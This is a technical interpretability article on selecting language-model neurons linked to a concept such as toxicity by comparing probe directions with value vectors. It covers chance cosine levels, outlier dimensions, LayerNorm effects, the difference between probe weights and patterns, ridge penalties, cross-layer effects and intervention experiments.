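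A short calculation shows what this means for selection with a probe. Take the ideal case uᵢ = a vᵢ, and split the hidden state into an amount q of the concept and a remainder y, so that x = qŵ + y, where ŵ is the probe direction at length 1. The neuron's contribution to the score is then

φ(gᵢ·x) × a × [q(ŵ·vᵢ)² + (vᵢ·y)(ŵ·vᵢ)]

The first term in the brackets contains the square of the dot product, so its effect is the same whether the value vector points towards the probe or away from it. When the concept is present (q is positive) and the gate is open, this term strengthens the concept if a is positive and weakens it if a is negative. The second term depends on the rest of the hidden state and can either strengthen or weaken the concept.

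In a gated layer, a ranking by cosine can therefore put enrichment neurons that may amplify the concept at the bottom because they point away from the probe, and depletion neurons that may suppress it at the top because they point towards the probe. Gerstner and Schütze found that in all 12 models, the typical cosine between uᵢ and vᵢ is positive in the earlier layers and negative at the end. In Llama-3.2-3B, with a cosine threshold of 0.5, a quarter of all neurons write in a direction similar to one they detect. The share reaches half in layers 7 to 11. Across the whole model, more than 80% of these neurons are conditional enrichment neurons.

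Two neurons from Gerstner and Schütze's case studies in OLMo-7B show the effect on single words. Neuron 10972 in layer 30 promotes "when" if its activation is negative, and many of its largest negative activations occur on "at" where the expected phrase is "at once". Neuron 9634 in layer 31 has a value vector that points away from forms of "again". On the token "once", where "again" is a plausible continuation, its gate reading is slightly below zero and its linear reading is positive. Their product is negative, so the neuron promotes "again". Each neuron would rank near the bottom for a probe of the word it promotes in these cases. Both were chosen because they are easy to interpret, so they don't indicate how common such cases are.

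One partial remedy is the product (w·uᵢ)(w·vᵢ), which can be computed from the weights alone. It stays the same when uᵢ and vᵢ both change sign, and it is positive for neurons that tend to strengthen the concept when their gate is open. It doesn't show when the gate is open. Yang and colleagues instead measure each neuron's average activation on text and sort neurons by the signs of that average and the dot product, which gives the four groups in their account of fine-tuning.

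### What counts as a high cosine

A cosine of 0.2 can be very large in a space with many dimensions, even though cosine runs from −1 to 1. As the number of dimensions grows, the angles between random vectors cluster more tightly around 90 degrees. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) work out how tightly in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*. For random vectors spread evenly in d dimensions, the cosine between two of them is close to normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. In GPT-2 medium, where d is 1,024, the standard deviation is 1/32, or about 0.031.

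The top-ranked neurons are the best of a very large number, though, so one should compare their cosines with the largest chance value rather than a typical one. In high dimensions, the cosines behave almost like independent draws from a normal distribution. *On the distribution of angles between the N shortest vectors* (2010) proves this for the angles within a fixed set of random vectors. The largest of n such draws lies roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. For the 98,304 neurons of GPT-2 medium, this gives 4.8, which a standard correction lowers to 4.4. The highest cosine with a meaningless direction should therefore be near 4.4 × 0.031, or 0.14, which is an angle of 82 degrees.

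The same reasoning gives the cosine cutoff expected by chance when a fixed number of neurons is selected. The values below assume evenly spread vectors and a selection of 256 neurons, the number Yang and colleagues used.

| Model | Dimensions | Neurons | Standard deviation | Expected maximum | Cosine of the 256th neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 1,024 | 98,304 | 0.031 | 0.14 | 0.087 |
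| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 239,616 | 0.021 | 0.095 | 0.064 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 458,752 | 0.016 | 0.074 | 0.051 |

The chance cutoff is about 0.094 for the 128 neurons that Lee, Bai and colleagues kept in GPT-2 medium. A cosine of 0.1 would therefore be unremarkable in GPT-2 medium but well above the expected maximum in Llama-3.1-8B, so one can't use the same fixed threshold for both models. Cai and colleagues mention a similar use of their results in statistics, where researchers who screen many variables treat a correlation as spurious if it is no larger than the largest of the same number of random correlations.

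A cosine far above chance can still reflect only a small part of what a neuron does. The squared cosine is the share of the value vector's squared length that lies along the probe. In GPT-2 medium, a cosine of 0.25 is eight standard deviations from zero, yet only 6% of the squared length lies along the probe and the other 94% is perpendicular to it. Setting the neuron to zero removes both parts, so if the output changes, the perpendicular part may be responsible.

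Value vectors that each have a low cosine with the probe can also sum to a vector that points in the probe's direction. Gerstner and Schütze point out that the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, yet each has a cosine of 0.71 with their sum, (1, 1). Similarly, 100 perpendicular value vectors of equal length can each have a cosine of 0.1 with the probe and sum to a vector that points exactly along it. In GPT-2 medium, many of these vectors would individually be hard to tell from chance. Checking only the top-ranked neurons could therefore almost entirely miss a concept that the model writes with many neurons.

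### Real vectors are not evenly spread

The table above assumes that all directions are equally likely, but in real models they are not. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that in models with very large activations in their middle layers, one or two directions explained 50% to 90% of the variance in hidden states at those layers. GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B have such large activations, with values around 8,000 in the Qwen model. Llama-3-8B, whose values stay below about 40, needed hundreds of directions.

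Such concentration raises the chance level. Suppose both the probe and the value vectors lie mostly within the same 100 of the 1,024 dimensions. The standard deviation of a random cosine is then 0.1 instead of 0.031, and the largest of 98,304 random cosines is about 0.42. Even a cosine of 0.3 would then not be evidence that a value vector is related to the concept. Hidden states and value vectors may concentrate in different directions, so the chance level has to be measured on the model itself.

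One way to estimate how high the top neurons would score if there were no concept to find is to assign the labels to the stored hidden states at random, train a new probe, and compute its cosines with all the value vectors, repeating this a few dozen times. This estimate can be too low because a probe trained on random labels may rely on directions in which the hidden states hardly vary. If value vectors rarely point in those directions, the shuffled probes will have low cosines and the real probe will look better than it should.

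Random directions that match the spread of the hidden states avoid this problem. Each direction is a weighted sum of the stored hidden states after their average is subtracted, with a separate random weight for each state drawn from a normal distribution. The sum tends to point in directions where the hidden states vary most. A stricter comparison uses a probe for an unrelated property, such as whether a comment contains a question. Neurons that are close to both this probe and the toxicity probe probably have little to do with toxicity in particular.

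### When a few dimensions dominate

Cosine similarity also depends on the scale of the individual dimensions. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosine between two hidden states into one term per dimension:

cos(a, b) = Σⱼ aⱼbⱼ / (|a| |b|)

They applied this to 500,000 random pairs of tokens in four models, including the smallest GPT-2, whose hidden states have 768 dimensions. In its last layer, a single dimension accounted for 76% of the average cosine, and three dimensions for 97%. Removing those three dimensions also changed which pairs looked similar, and the new cosines explained only 23% of the variation in the original ones.

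Next, they set each dimension to zero in turn and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In GPT-2 and in XLNet, another language model of the time, the dimensions that dominated cosine similarity had almost no influence on the predictions. In BERT the mismatch was smaller. To correct for this, they standardized each dimension by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Cosines between words then agreed better with human judgments of similarity in nearly all layers.

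Later work has qualified the claim that these dimensions hardly matter. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) reports that in several small fine-tuned models, including GPT-2, a threshold on a single dominant dimension could solve some tasks almost as well as the full model. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied eight newer models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In each model, they found 4 to 38 dimensions that had extreme values on at least half of all inputs, and set these to zero in the last layer. Next-token accuracy fell from 49.9% to 32.2% in Qwen-14B and from 43.0% to 34.3% in Pythia-12B, but barely changed in OPT-13B and Gemma-9B. Zeroing the same number of random dimensions never lowered accuracy by more than 0.1%.

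In most of these models, the dominant dimensions raise the scores of frequent tokens such as "the" and "in". The 2021 finding is not a general rule, but the two results don't necessarily conflict, since Timkey and van Schijndel removed one dimension at a time from older and smaller models.

A related debate concerns massive activations, even more extreme values that appear only at certain tokens, often the first. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes models of 160 and 290 million parameters with a separate, protected channel for the output. The massive activation reappeared inside that channel, which the paper takes as evidence that it has a function. Massive activations could affect a toxicity probe whose inputs are hidden states averaged over all tokens of a comment. If the first token's hidden state is very large and similar in every comment, it makes up more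 of the average in short comments than in long ones. If toxic comments are also shorter than others, the probe could partly detect length.

All of this concerns hidden states, whereas the selection method compares a probe with value vectors. A dimension with huge values in the hidden state may have a tiny weight in the probe, because a small weight is enough. The effect on cosine can then be the reverse of what Timkey and van Schijndel describe. For example, suppose there are two dimensions, the second with values ten times as large as the first, and the probe is w = (1, 0.1) and the value vector is v = (1, 10). Their dot product is 2 and their cosine is only 0.20. If the second dimension is measured in units ten times as large, the value vector becomes (1, 1), and the probe must also become (1, 1) to give the same scores. The dot product is still 2, but the cosine is now 1.

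Rescaling the hidden dimensions changes only the units of the neuron and the probe. The dot product and the probe contribution stay the same, but the cosine, and hence the ranking, depends on a choice of scale that may not have been deliberate. If a probe is trained on standardized hidden states, its weights are in the new units, so one has to divide each entry of the value vectors by the standard deviation used for that dimension before comparing them. Computing the terms wⱼvᵢⱼ / (|w| |vᵢ|) for the top neurons shows how much each dimension contributes to the cosine. If two or three dimensions supply most of it, one can remove them and check whether the same neurons still rank highest.

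### Normalization

GPT-2 applies layer normalization, or LayerNorm, to the last hidden state before computing token scores:

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − mean(x)) / s(x) + β

Here s(x) is the standard deviation of the entries of x (plus a small constant to avoid division by zero), γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The score of a probe trained on the hidden state before this step is exactly linear in that state, so each neuron's contribution to the score can be computed exactly. The token scores, which determine what the model writes, are not linear in that state.

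Part of the normalization is harmless. As Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, explain, one can absorb the subtraction of the mean, γ and β into neighbouring weights, but not the division by s(x). For a probe or a token embedding w that reads the normalized state, this gives

w·LN(x) = (w′·x) / s(x) + constant

where w′ is γ ⊙ w minus the average of its entries. The direction to compare with the value vectors is therefore w′. Using w itself can change the ranking if the entries of γ differ much.

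For a given token, dividing by s(x) affects all neurons equally as long as s(x) stays fixed, but removing a neuron changes s(x). Baroni and colleagues measured the error from ignoring this change in the smallest GPT-2, for attention heads rather than neurons. They subtracted a head's output from the last hidden state and compared the true change in the correct token's score with the usual estimate, which holds s(x) fixed. On average, the two differed by 49% of the true change.

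For single neurons the error is usually much smaller. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) replaced the activations of last-layer neurons with their averages, once with s(x) fixed and once with s(x) free to change. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two versions had about the same effect on the model's prediction error. But for six neurons they call entropy neurons, holding s(x) fixed removed a large part of the effect, and in some cases most of it.

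Entropy neurons have unusually long value vectors that are almost orthogonal to every token's output embedding, so they hardly change any token's score directly. They make the hidden state longer, which increases s(x) and shrinks all differences between token scores. For example, if one token leads another by 2.2 points, a 10% increase in s(x) reduces the lead to 2.0 and the odds from about 9:1 to about 7.4:1. The model becomes less confident, but its top-ranked token usually stays the same. Stolfo and colleagues found such neurons in several model families, including Llama 2 and Gemma.

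An entropy neuron can thus make an insult less probable even though its value vector is almost unrelated to insults. The value vector will have a cosine near zero with a direction made from token embeddings, and with a trained probe that lies close to such embeddings. The dot product and the probe contribution don't detect the neuron's effect either, because both measure movement along the probe and the effect doesn't depend on that movement.

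Baroni and colleagues offer a way to check how much this matters. They removed the normalization from all four sizes of GPT-2 by fine-tuning the models while replacing s(x) with a constant one layer at a time. In the resulting models, the estimate of a component's direct effect on token scores is exact, and the entropy neurons have no effect. The modified GPT-2 medium took 500 fine-tuning steps, and its cross-entropy loss on filtered test text is about 0.10 higher than the original's. Anyone who has selected toxicity neurons in GPT-2 medium could repeat the selection in the modified version, but the two models are similar rather than identical inside, so a neuron that matters in one may not matter equally in the other.

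## Which direction should stand for the concept

Cosine similarity, the dot product and the probe contribution all use the probe direction w, which is trained to detect the concept as accurately as possible. A neuron, however, writes its value vector into the hidden state, and the direction that best detects a concept usually differs from the direction in which hidden states move when the concept appears. A value vector can therefore align with one of these directions but not the other.

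### Filters and patterns

Researchers who decode brain recordings have the same problem. They train linear classifiers on signals from many sensors and want to use the weights to locate a signal's source in the brain. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain why the weights can mislead. They distinguish a filter, the weights that best extract a signal from the recording, from a pattern, which describes how the recording changes when the signal changes. A sensor that picks up only noise has a zero entry in the pattern but can have a large weight in the filter, because subtracting its reading removes the same noise from other sensors.

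The weights of a linear probe are a filter. The corresponding pattern is

a = Cov(h) w

where Cov(h) is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. Entry j of a is the covariance between dimension j of the hidden state and the probe's score w·h. A dimension that the probe uses only to cancel noise hardly varies with the score, so its entry is close to zero.

When a concept is either present or absent, there is a shorter route to the pattern. The class-mean difference is the average hidden state of texts with the concept, μ₁, minus the average of those without it, μ₀. Suppose one fits the probe by ordinary least squares to labels y of 1 and 0. Its weights are then Cov(h)⁻¹Cov(h, y), and multiplying by Cov(h) gives

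a = Cov(h, y) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

where p is the share of texts with the concept. The pattern therefore points exactly along the class-mean difference. For other kinds of linear probe this is usually a good approximation.

### An example in two dimensions

Let s be the amount of the concept in a text and n the amount of something unrelated, which counts as noise here. The concept moves the hidden state along (1, 0) and the noise moves it along (1, 1):

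h = s(1, 0) + n(1, 1) = (s + n, n)

The first coordinate is the concept s plus noise n, and the second is n alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are (1, −1) and its score is (s + n) − n = s. If s and n are independent and each has variance 1, the covariance matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, 0), the direction in which the concept moves the hidden state.

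Now take three neurons with different value vectors.

| Value vector | Cosine with the probe (1, −1) | Cosine with the pattern (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.71 | 1 |
| (0, −1) | 0.71 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0.71 |

The neurons (1, 0) and (0, −1) raise the probe's score equally, although only (1, 0) writes the concept's pattern. The neuron (0, −1) raises the score by lowering the noise coordinate, which the probe subtracts. Comparing neurons with the pattern instead leads to a different error, because the neuron (1, 1) has a cosine of 0.71 with the pattern but writes only noise.

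Which ranking is more useful depends on how later layers read the hidden state, which can't be determined from the geometry alone. If they read only the first coordinate, (0, −1) has no effect on them, and (1, 1) has as much effect as (1, 0). If they subtract the second coordinate as the probe does, (0, −1) has the same effect as (1, 0), and (1, 1) has none.

### How far apart the two directions are in language models

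Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, measured the gap in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They let each model reason step by step about a question and stored the hidden state at every generated token. Next, they gave the model the same question with the instruction to answer immediately, and replaced the last hidden state of that prompt with one of the stored ones. They labelled the stored state "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. They trained 150 probes to predict this label from the stored state, one for each combination of 25 tasks, three late layers and two models.

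The probes worked fairly well. A probe ranked a random recovering state above a random failed one 84% of the time in Llama and 80% in Qwen, averaged over tasks at the middle of the three layers. But the weights pointed in very different directions from the patterns.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Median cosine, probe weights and pattern | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Median cosine, pattern and class-mean difference | 0.99 | 0.99 |
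| Stability of the probe weights | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Stability of the pattern and of the class-mean difference | 0.99 | 0.99 |

To measure stability, Mehrafarin and Konstas split each task's questions into five parts and trained each probe five times, leaving out a different part each time. The table gives the median cosine between the two least similar of the five versions. Any two versions share three quarters of their training questions, so a cosine of 0.82 is rather low. Two teams using the same procedure on partly different texts could get noticeably different lists of neurons.

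The cosine of 0.99 between the pattern and the class-mean difference is expected, because the two directions are identical by construction for a least-squares probe. The low cosine of 0.30 between the weights and the pattern is more informative. It corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees, with only 9% of the squared length of one vector lying along the other.

The choice of direction can change which neurons are selected. If a value vector in Llama-3.1-8B has a cosine of 0.2 with the probe and is otherwise unrelated to the concept, its expected cosine with the pattern is 0.2 × 0.30, or 0.06. If the model's value vectors pointed in random directions, the 256th-highest cosine would be 0.051, so a neuron that stands out clearly in the probe ranking could be near the cutoff in the pattern ranking. The labels in this study concern reasoning rather than toxicity, and the gap between probe and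 pattern may be smaller or larger for other concepts.

Stability also doesn't guarantee that a direction affects the output. Mehrafarin and Konstas built a separate direction for each question from the averages of its recovering and failed states. Rotating the prompt's last hidden state to point along it raised Llama's accuracy from 46% to 85%. When they instead used the average of these directions over all the questions of a task, accuracy stayed at 46%.

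### Tests against a known direction

Nobody knows the true direction of a concept in a language model, but in an image model one can measure it by inserting the concept into images. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) did this in *Navigating Neural Space*, for example by stamping a date on photographs of skin lesions. They took the difference between a network's activations with and without the stamp as the true direction. They then compared it with the weights of a linear classifier and with the pattern, which for two classes is the difference between the class means. The pattern was closer to the true direction in all 13 convolutional layers of the VGG16 network and on all three datasets. As expected, the classifier's weights were better at separating images with the concept from images without it.

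They also tested whether the difference matters in practice. They stamped 1% of the melanoma images so that the network would learn to rely on the stamp, then fine-tuned it to ignore a chosen direction. In VGG16, 62% of the relevance (a measure of which parts of the image influence the output) was on the stamp before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with the pattern reduced this to 26%, while using the weights of four kinds of linear model reduced it only to 54–60%. In two other networks the advantage was tiny. The pattern lowered the figure from 30% to 28% in one and from 55% to 52% in the other, while the linear models' weights lowered it by at most one point.

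### What a penalty on the weights changes

Most probes include a penalty that discourages large weights. Researchers usually add it to prevent overfitting, but it also changes which direction the probe finds. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, work this out for regression probes, which predict a number. They describe the hidden states by their principal directions, which are perpendicular and uncorrelated with each other. With a ridge penalty of strength λ and n examples, the weight on each principal direction is

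weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

Without a penalty, the formula divides by the variance alone, so a direction in which the hidden states hardly vary can get a large weight. Suppose one direction has variance 10 and covariance 1 with the target, and a second has variance 0.001 and covariance 0.001. The second direction's correlation with the target is ten times weaker, but its weight is 1 and the first direction's is 0.1. If λ/n is 1, the second direction's weight falls to 0.001, while the first's only falls to 0.09.

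As the penalty grows very large, the variances in the denominator stop mattering and the weights become proportional to the covariance with the target, which is the pattern. Increasing the penalty therefore moves the probe gradually from the filter to the pattern, so weakly and strongly penalized probes can rank neurons very differently, even if both use the same data.

Emneby and colleagues then tested which setting gives a direction that the model uses. They trained probes on layer 8 of Llama-2-7B to predict a person's year of birth from the hidden state at the last token of the name. To test a direction, they took two people born in different decades and replaced the component of the first person's hidden state along that direction with the second person's. If the model uses the direction, its prediction should move to the second person's decade. As a reference, they used distributed alignment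 search, which learns a direction by gradient descent on the results of these replacements.

| | No penalty | Ridge penalty chosen by intervention | Trained on interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in reading the year (target variance 1) | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Error after the replacement, in squared decades | 13.7 | 7.1 | 6.4 |
| Variance along the direction | 0.02 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| Angle to the direction trained on interventions | 84.7° | 26.3° | 0° |

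The probe without a penalty reads the year best on the data used to fit it, but replacing its component leaves the error at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The ridge probe reads the year less accurately, but replacing its component roughly halves the error. The remaining error is about 2.7 decades (the square root of 7.1), so the ridge probe captures only part of how the model stores the year.

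Part of the failure comes from the test. The hidden states vary about 13 times less along the unpenalized direction than along the ridge direction, so swapping two people's components along it changes the hidden state very little. A neuron that wrote strongly along the same direction might have more effect. The team partly addressed this by searching all combinations of the 100 principal directions with the largest weights, and found none that changed the prediction.

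Testing the probe on new data doesn't always reveal the problem. It did in Llama-2-7B, where the unpenalized probe's error rose from 0.05 on its training examples to 0.38 on new ones. But in a small transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process, the unpenalized probe was about ten times as accurate as the ridge probe on held-out sequences, yet changing the hidden state along its directions had almost no effect. Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the penalty by the effect of interventions. In Llama-2-7B, this effect was strongest at an intermediate penalty and weaker at higher ones, so the pure pattern wasn't the best direction there.

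These results cover regression probes in one language model and one toy model. Most toxicity and verification probes are classifiers, and Emneby and colleagues leave the theory for classifiers to later work. Mehrafarin and Konstas penalized their classifiers, choosing the penalty strength for accuracy on held-out questions, but the cosines between the weights and the pattern were still only 0.30 and 0.23. Tuning a penalty for accuracy evidently doesn't bring the weights close to the pattern.

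### Features that accompany the concept

Neither the filter nor the pattern can separate a concept from features that usually occur with it. If toxic comments in the training data are often in capital letters, both directions may contain a component for capitals, and the method may select neurons unrelated to insults.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how much of a probe's accuracy can come from such features. They trained probes for 148 kinds of object, such as cars and horses, on the activations of the image network ResNet50. For each object, they collected images that the probe wrongly classified as containing it, and trained a second probe with these images as the positive examples. None of the second probe's training images contained the object, yet it detected the object with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary probe and 50% for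 guessing. The average cosine between the two probes was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the probes for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms.

In another test, they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random ones. Accuracy fell from 83% to 55% for the ordinary probes and from 80% to 54% for the class-mean difference. More training data improved the ordinary probes but not the class-mean difference. A classifier can adjust to a few counterexamples, such as a horse on a beach, but they barely change an average. The class-mean difference is therefore robust to noise but includes everything that tends to appear with the concept.

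The two directions were also much more alike here than in the language models, with a cosine that the paper calls surprisingly high. Each probe was trained on only 100 images, far fewer than its number of dimensions. That is presumably too little data to learn which noise the dimensions share, so the classifier could cancel little of it. The gap between filter and pattern therefore depends partly on how much data the probe has.

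Choosing better examples addresses the problem more directly than changing the formula. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) looked for the direction that an image network uses for the background behind a bird. They pasted 64 birds onto both a land and a water background and averaged the differences between the two versions, so that everything except the background cancelled out. For toxicity, one could write pairs of comments that differ only in the insult. The false-positive method also applies to toxicity. One could train a second probe on harmless comments that the first probe flags as toxic, and be suspicious of neurons that rank high for both.

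### Matching the direction to the question

The probe's weights w are still the right vector for finding which neurons move the probe's score, because the probe contribution mᵢ(w·vᵢ) measures exactly that. Replacing w with the pattern would give the wrong answer. This matters, for instance, to someone who monitors a model with a probe and wants to know what triggers it. In the two-dimensional example, the neuron (0, −1) does trigger the probe.

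The reply doesn't cover the claim that such a neuron writes the concept or influences the output. Pahde and colleagues similarly prefer the pattern when a method needs the direction of the concept itself, but suggest the classifier's weights for deciding whether the concept is present. Fel and colleagues also reserve the class-mean difference for when one needs to know how activations change with the concept. In their experiments on making a network ignore the background, the class-mean difference worked better than the classifier weights they tried.

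| Question | Suitable direction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Which neurons move this probe's score? | Probe weights | The model may not read the concept as the probe does |
| Which neurons write what changes when the concept appears? | Class-mean difference | Includes features that accompany the concept |
| Which neurons directly raise certain words? | Difference of the words' output embeddings | Works only for concepts that a few words capture |
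| Which neurons change the output through the concept? | Probe with a penalty chosen by intervention, or a direction trained on interventions | Requires many forward passes, and the neurons themselves still need testing |

Selecting neurons by how closely their value vectors align with a toxicity probe identifies those that would most raise the probe's score, ignoring vector length and activation. Researchers usually want to know which neurons drive the model's toxic predictions. Once the hidden states are stored, computing the difference between the class means requires no extra model runs, so it is easy to rank the neurons by both directions and see which ones are near the top of both lists.

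### Comparing a reader with a writer

The cosine similarity between a probe and a value vector depends on the coordinates used for the hidden states. A probe is a linear function that takes a hidden state and returns a number, while a value vector is a displacement of the hidden state. Both are lists of numbers of the same length, but they transform differently when the coordinates change. If h′ = Mh are the hidden states in new coordinates, a value vector v becomes Mv, while the probe's weights w must become (M⁻¹)ᵀw to give the same scores. The dot product w·v stays the same, but the cosine generally changes unless M preserves lengths and angles. For example, rescaling individual dimensions can completely reorder a ranking by cosine.

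To speak of an angle between a probe and a value vector, one first has to turn the probe into a displacement, and this requires an inner product, a rule for lengths and angles. Write it as ⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀGb, where G is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive length. The displacement that corresponds to the probe is G⁻¹w, and its cosine with a value vector v is

cos(w, v) = (w·v) / (√(wᵀG⁻¹w) √(vᵀGv))

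The numerator doesn't depend on G, and the first root is the same for every neuron. The choice of inner product therefore affects the ranking of neurons only through how it measures the length of a value vector.

Ordinary cosine similarity sets G to the identity matrix. If G is instead the inverse covariance Cov(h)⁻¹, the displacement that corresponds to the probe w is Cov(h)w, which is the pattern. In the two-dimensional example, this choice gives the neurons (1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, 1) cosines of 1, 0.71 and 0. It ranks (1, 0), which writes only the concept, first and gives a score of zero to (1, 1), which writes only noise. Neither column of the earlier table does both.

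Park, Choe and Veitch proposed another inner product, based on how the model turns hidden states into words. As summarized in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025), they describe each two-valued concept, such as male or female, by two directions. One is the direction shared by the differences between the output embeddings of word pairs such as "king" and "queen". It reads the hidden state, as a probe does. The other is the direction in which the last hidden state moves when the context changes only that concept, so it is suitable for steering. An inner product is "causal" if it makes concepts that can vary independently perpendicular to each other. Under such an inner product, a concept's two directions correspond. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes this as unifying three definitions of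 a linear representation, one of which is that a linear probe can measure the concept.

Park, Choe and Veitch use the covariance of the output embeddings of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. If G is that covariance matrix, the squared length vᵀGv of a value vector v is the variance, across the vocabulary, of the scores eₜ·v that the neuron adds to the tokens. A neuron then ranks high if it changes the probe's output a lot relative to how much the scores it adds vary across tokens. A neuron that raises all scores equally has length zero, as it should, because an equal rise leaves the probabilities unchanged.

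This inner product can also make cosine similarity misleading for entropy neurons. They hardly change any token's score directly, so their length under it is close to zero, and dividing by that length can turn a negligible dot product into a large cosine. The inner product is also defined for the last layer, where the output embeddings are applied to the hidden state, and its lengths and angles may not suit layer 12. More generally, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of claims, which differ in which representations they treat as the same. Two studies that report "high cosine similarity" in different coordinates may therefore be making different claims.

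### When the probe and the neuron are in different layers

Lee, Bai and colleagues compared one last-layer probe with value vectors from every layer of GPT-2 medium. A value vector added in layer 12 stays in the running sum, so its dot product with the probe correctly gives its direct effect on the last hidden state. But the layers in between also take the neuron's output as input, and the dot product leaves out how this changes what they add to the sum.

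For a small change, one can describe all of this with a matrix J, which turns a change in the hidden state after the neuron's layer into the resulting change in the last hidden state. The neuron then moves the probe's score by about

mᵢ w·(Jvᵢ) = mᵢ (Jᵀw)·vᵢ

The direction to compare with the value vector is therefore Jᵀw. It equals w only if the later layers' responses have no effect on the probe's score. Those responses depend on the text, so Jᵀw does too, and no single direction is right for all inputs. For example, the usual selection would miss a neuron in layer 12 that signals hostile text in a direction perpendicular to the last-layer probe, even if layer 20 turned that signal into higher scores for insults.

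An experiment by Fel and colleagues shows that a network can change the form of a representation within two layers. They trained an image network to distinguish land birds from water birds, while a procedure at layer 9 removed the background information that a linear probe could use. At that layer, a newly trained linear probe ranked a random water background above a random land background only 59% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, whereas a nonlinear probe did so over 98% of the time. Two layers later, linear probes could detect the background again. The network had trained with the removal in place, so the result doesn't show that language models normally do the same.

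The last layer may also be a poor source of directions that the model uses. When Emneby and colleagues trained a separate birth-year probe for each layer of Llama-2-7B, interventions worked best at layer 8 of 32. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that in several late layers of their image network, moving the activations along the "dog" direction did not particularly favour dog breeds. They attribute this to directions that fail to capture the concept rather than to less accurate probes, and advise against choosing a layer by accuracy alone.

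If one trains a separate probe at each layer, as Lee, Sun and colleagues did, each probe should take the hidden state after the feed-forward layer has added its output. Otherwise, the probe's training data won't include what that layer's neurons add. Even if a probe matches a value vector in the same layer, later layers may keep the information, change it or leave it unused.

Before relying on a last-layer probe, one can compare the class-mean differences at two layers to see how much the concept's direction changes between them. The hidden state is a running sum, so the difference at the last layer equals the difference after layer 12 plus the class-mean differences of everything that later layers add. If the differences at the two layers point in nearly the same direction, a single direction can reasonably represent the concept at both. Comparing probe weights is less reliable, because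 they can differ noticeably between training runs even at the same layer.

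## Experiments that test whether selected neurons drive a prediction

Ranking neurons only identifies candidates, whichever direction researchers use to rank them. To test whether a candidate drives a prediction, they change something while the model runs and compare the output with that of an unmodified run. One common method changes the hidden state rather than the neuron.

### What each intervention changes

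One can write the subtraction that Lee, Bai and colleagues used as

h′ = h − αvᵢ

Here h is the last hidden state and α is a number the experimenter chooses. Apart from normalization, the score of token t changes by −α(eₜ·vᵢ). This change does not depend on the activation mᵢ, so the experiment tests the direction rather than the neuron. For a single next token, the experiment adds little to the vocabulary projection, which already gives eₜ·vᵢ. It is more informative over longer passages, where readers can see whether the model starts producing harmless text or nonsense.

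Subtracting αvᵢ can also create hidden states that the model never reaches by itself. The hidden state already includes the neuron's contribution mᵢvᵢ, so the subtraction leaves (mᵢ − α)vᵢ. If α is 1 and the neuron was inactive (mᵢ = 0), this equals the direct contribution of an activation of −1, which is far below any value GELU produces.

The other interventions replace the activation with some number z, which changes the layer's output by (z − mᵢ)vᵢ. Setting z to zero removes the neuron's contribution and changes nothing if the neuron was already inactive. Setting z to the neuron's average activation removes only the deviation from that average, so a neuron that is equally active on all texts will seem to have no effect. Activation patching takes z from another run, for example on the same comment without the insult. Raising the activation tests whether the neuron can produce the effect.

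| Intervention | Change to the hidden state | What a change in the output establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the value vector from the last hidden state | −αvᵢ | The direction affects the output |
| Set the activation to zero | −mᵢvᵢ | The neuron's activity on this text matters |
| Set it to its average m̄ᵢ | (m̄ᵢ − mᵢ)vᵢ | The departure from its usual activity matters |
| Patch it from text x′ into text x | (mᵢ(x′) − mᵢ(x))vᵢ | The neuron carries part of the difference between the texts |
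| Increase it to z | (z − mᵢ)vᵢ | The neuron can produce the effect, whether or not it normally does |

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) formally defines the same distinction. Fixing an activation at a number is a "hard" intervention, because a constant replaces the function that normally computes the activation. Subtracting a vector is a "soft" intervention on a different variable, the last hidden state. It changes how the model computes that state but leaves the neuron's own function in place.

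Interventions on the same neuron can also differ greatly in size. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put them on a common scale, using pairs of statements that differ in one detail, so that one is true and the other false. Let x be the statement under test, x′ its partner, and c the midpoint between the neuron's two activations. Setting the activation to z then amounts to a dose of

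λ = 2(z − c) / (mᵢ(x) − mᵢ(x′))

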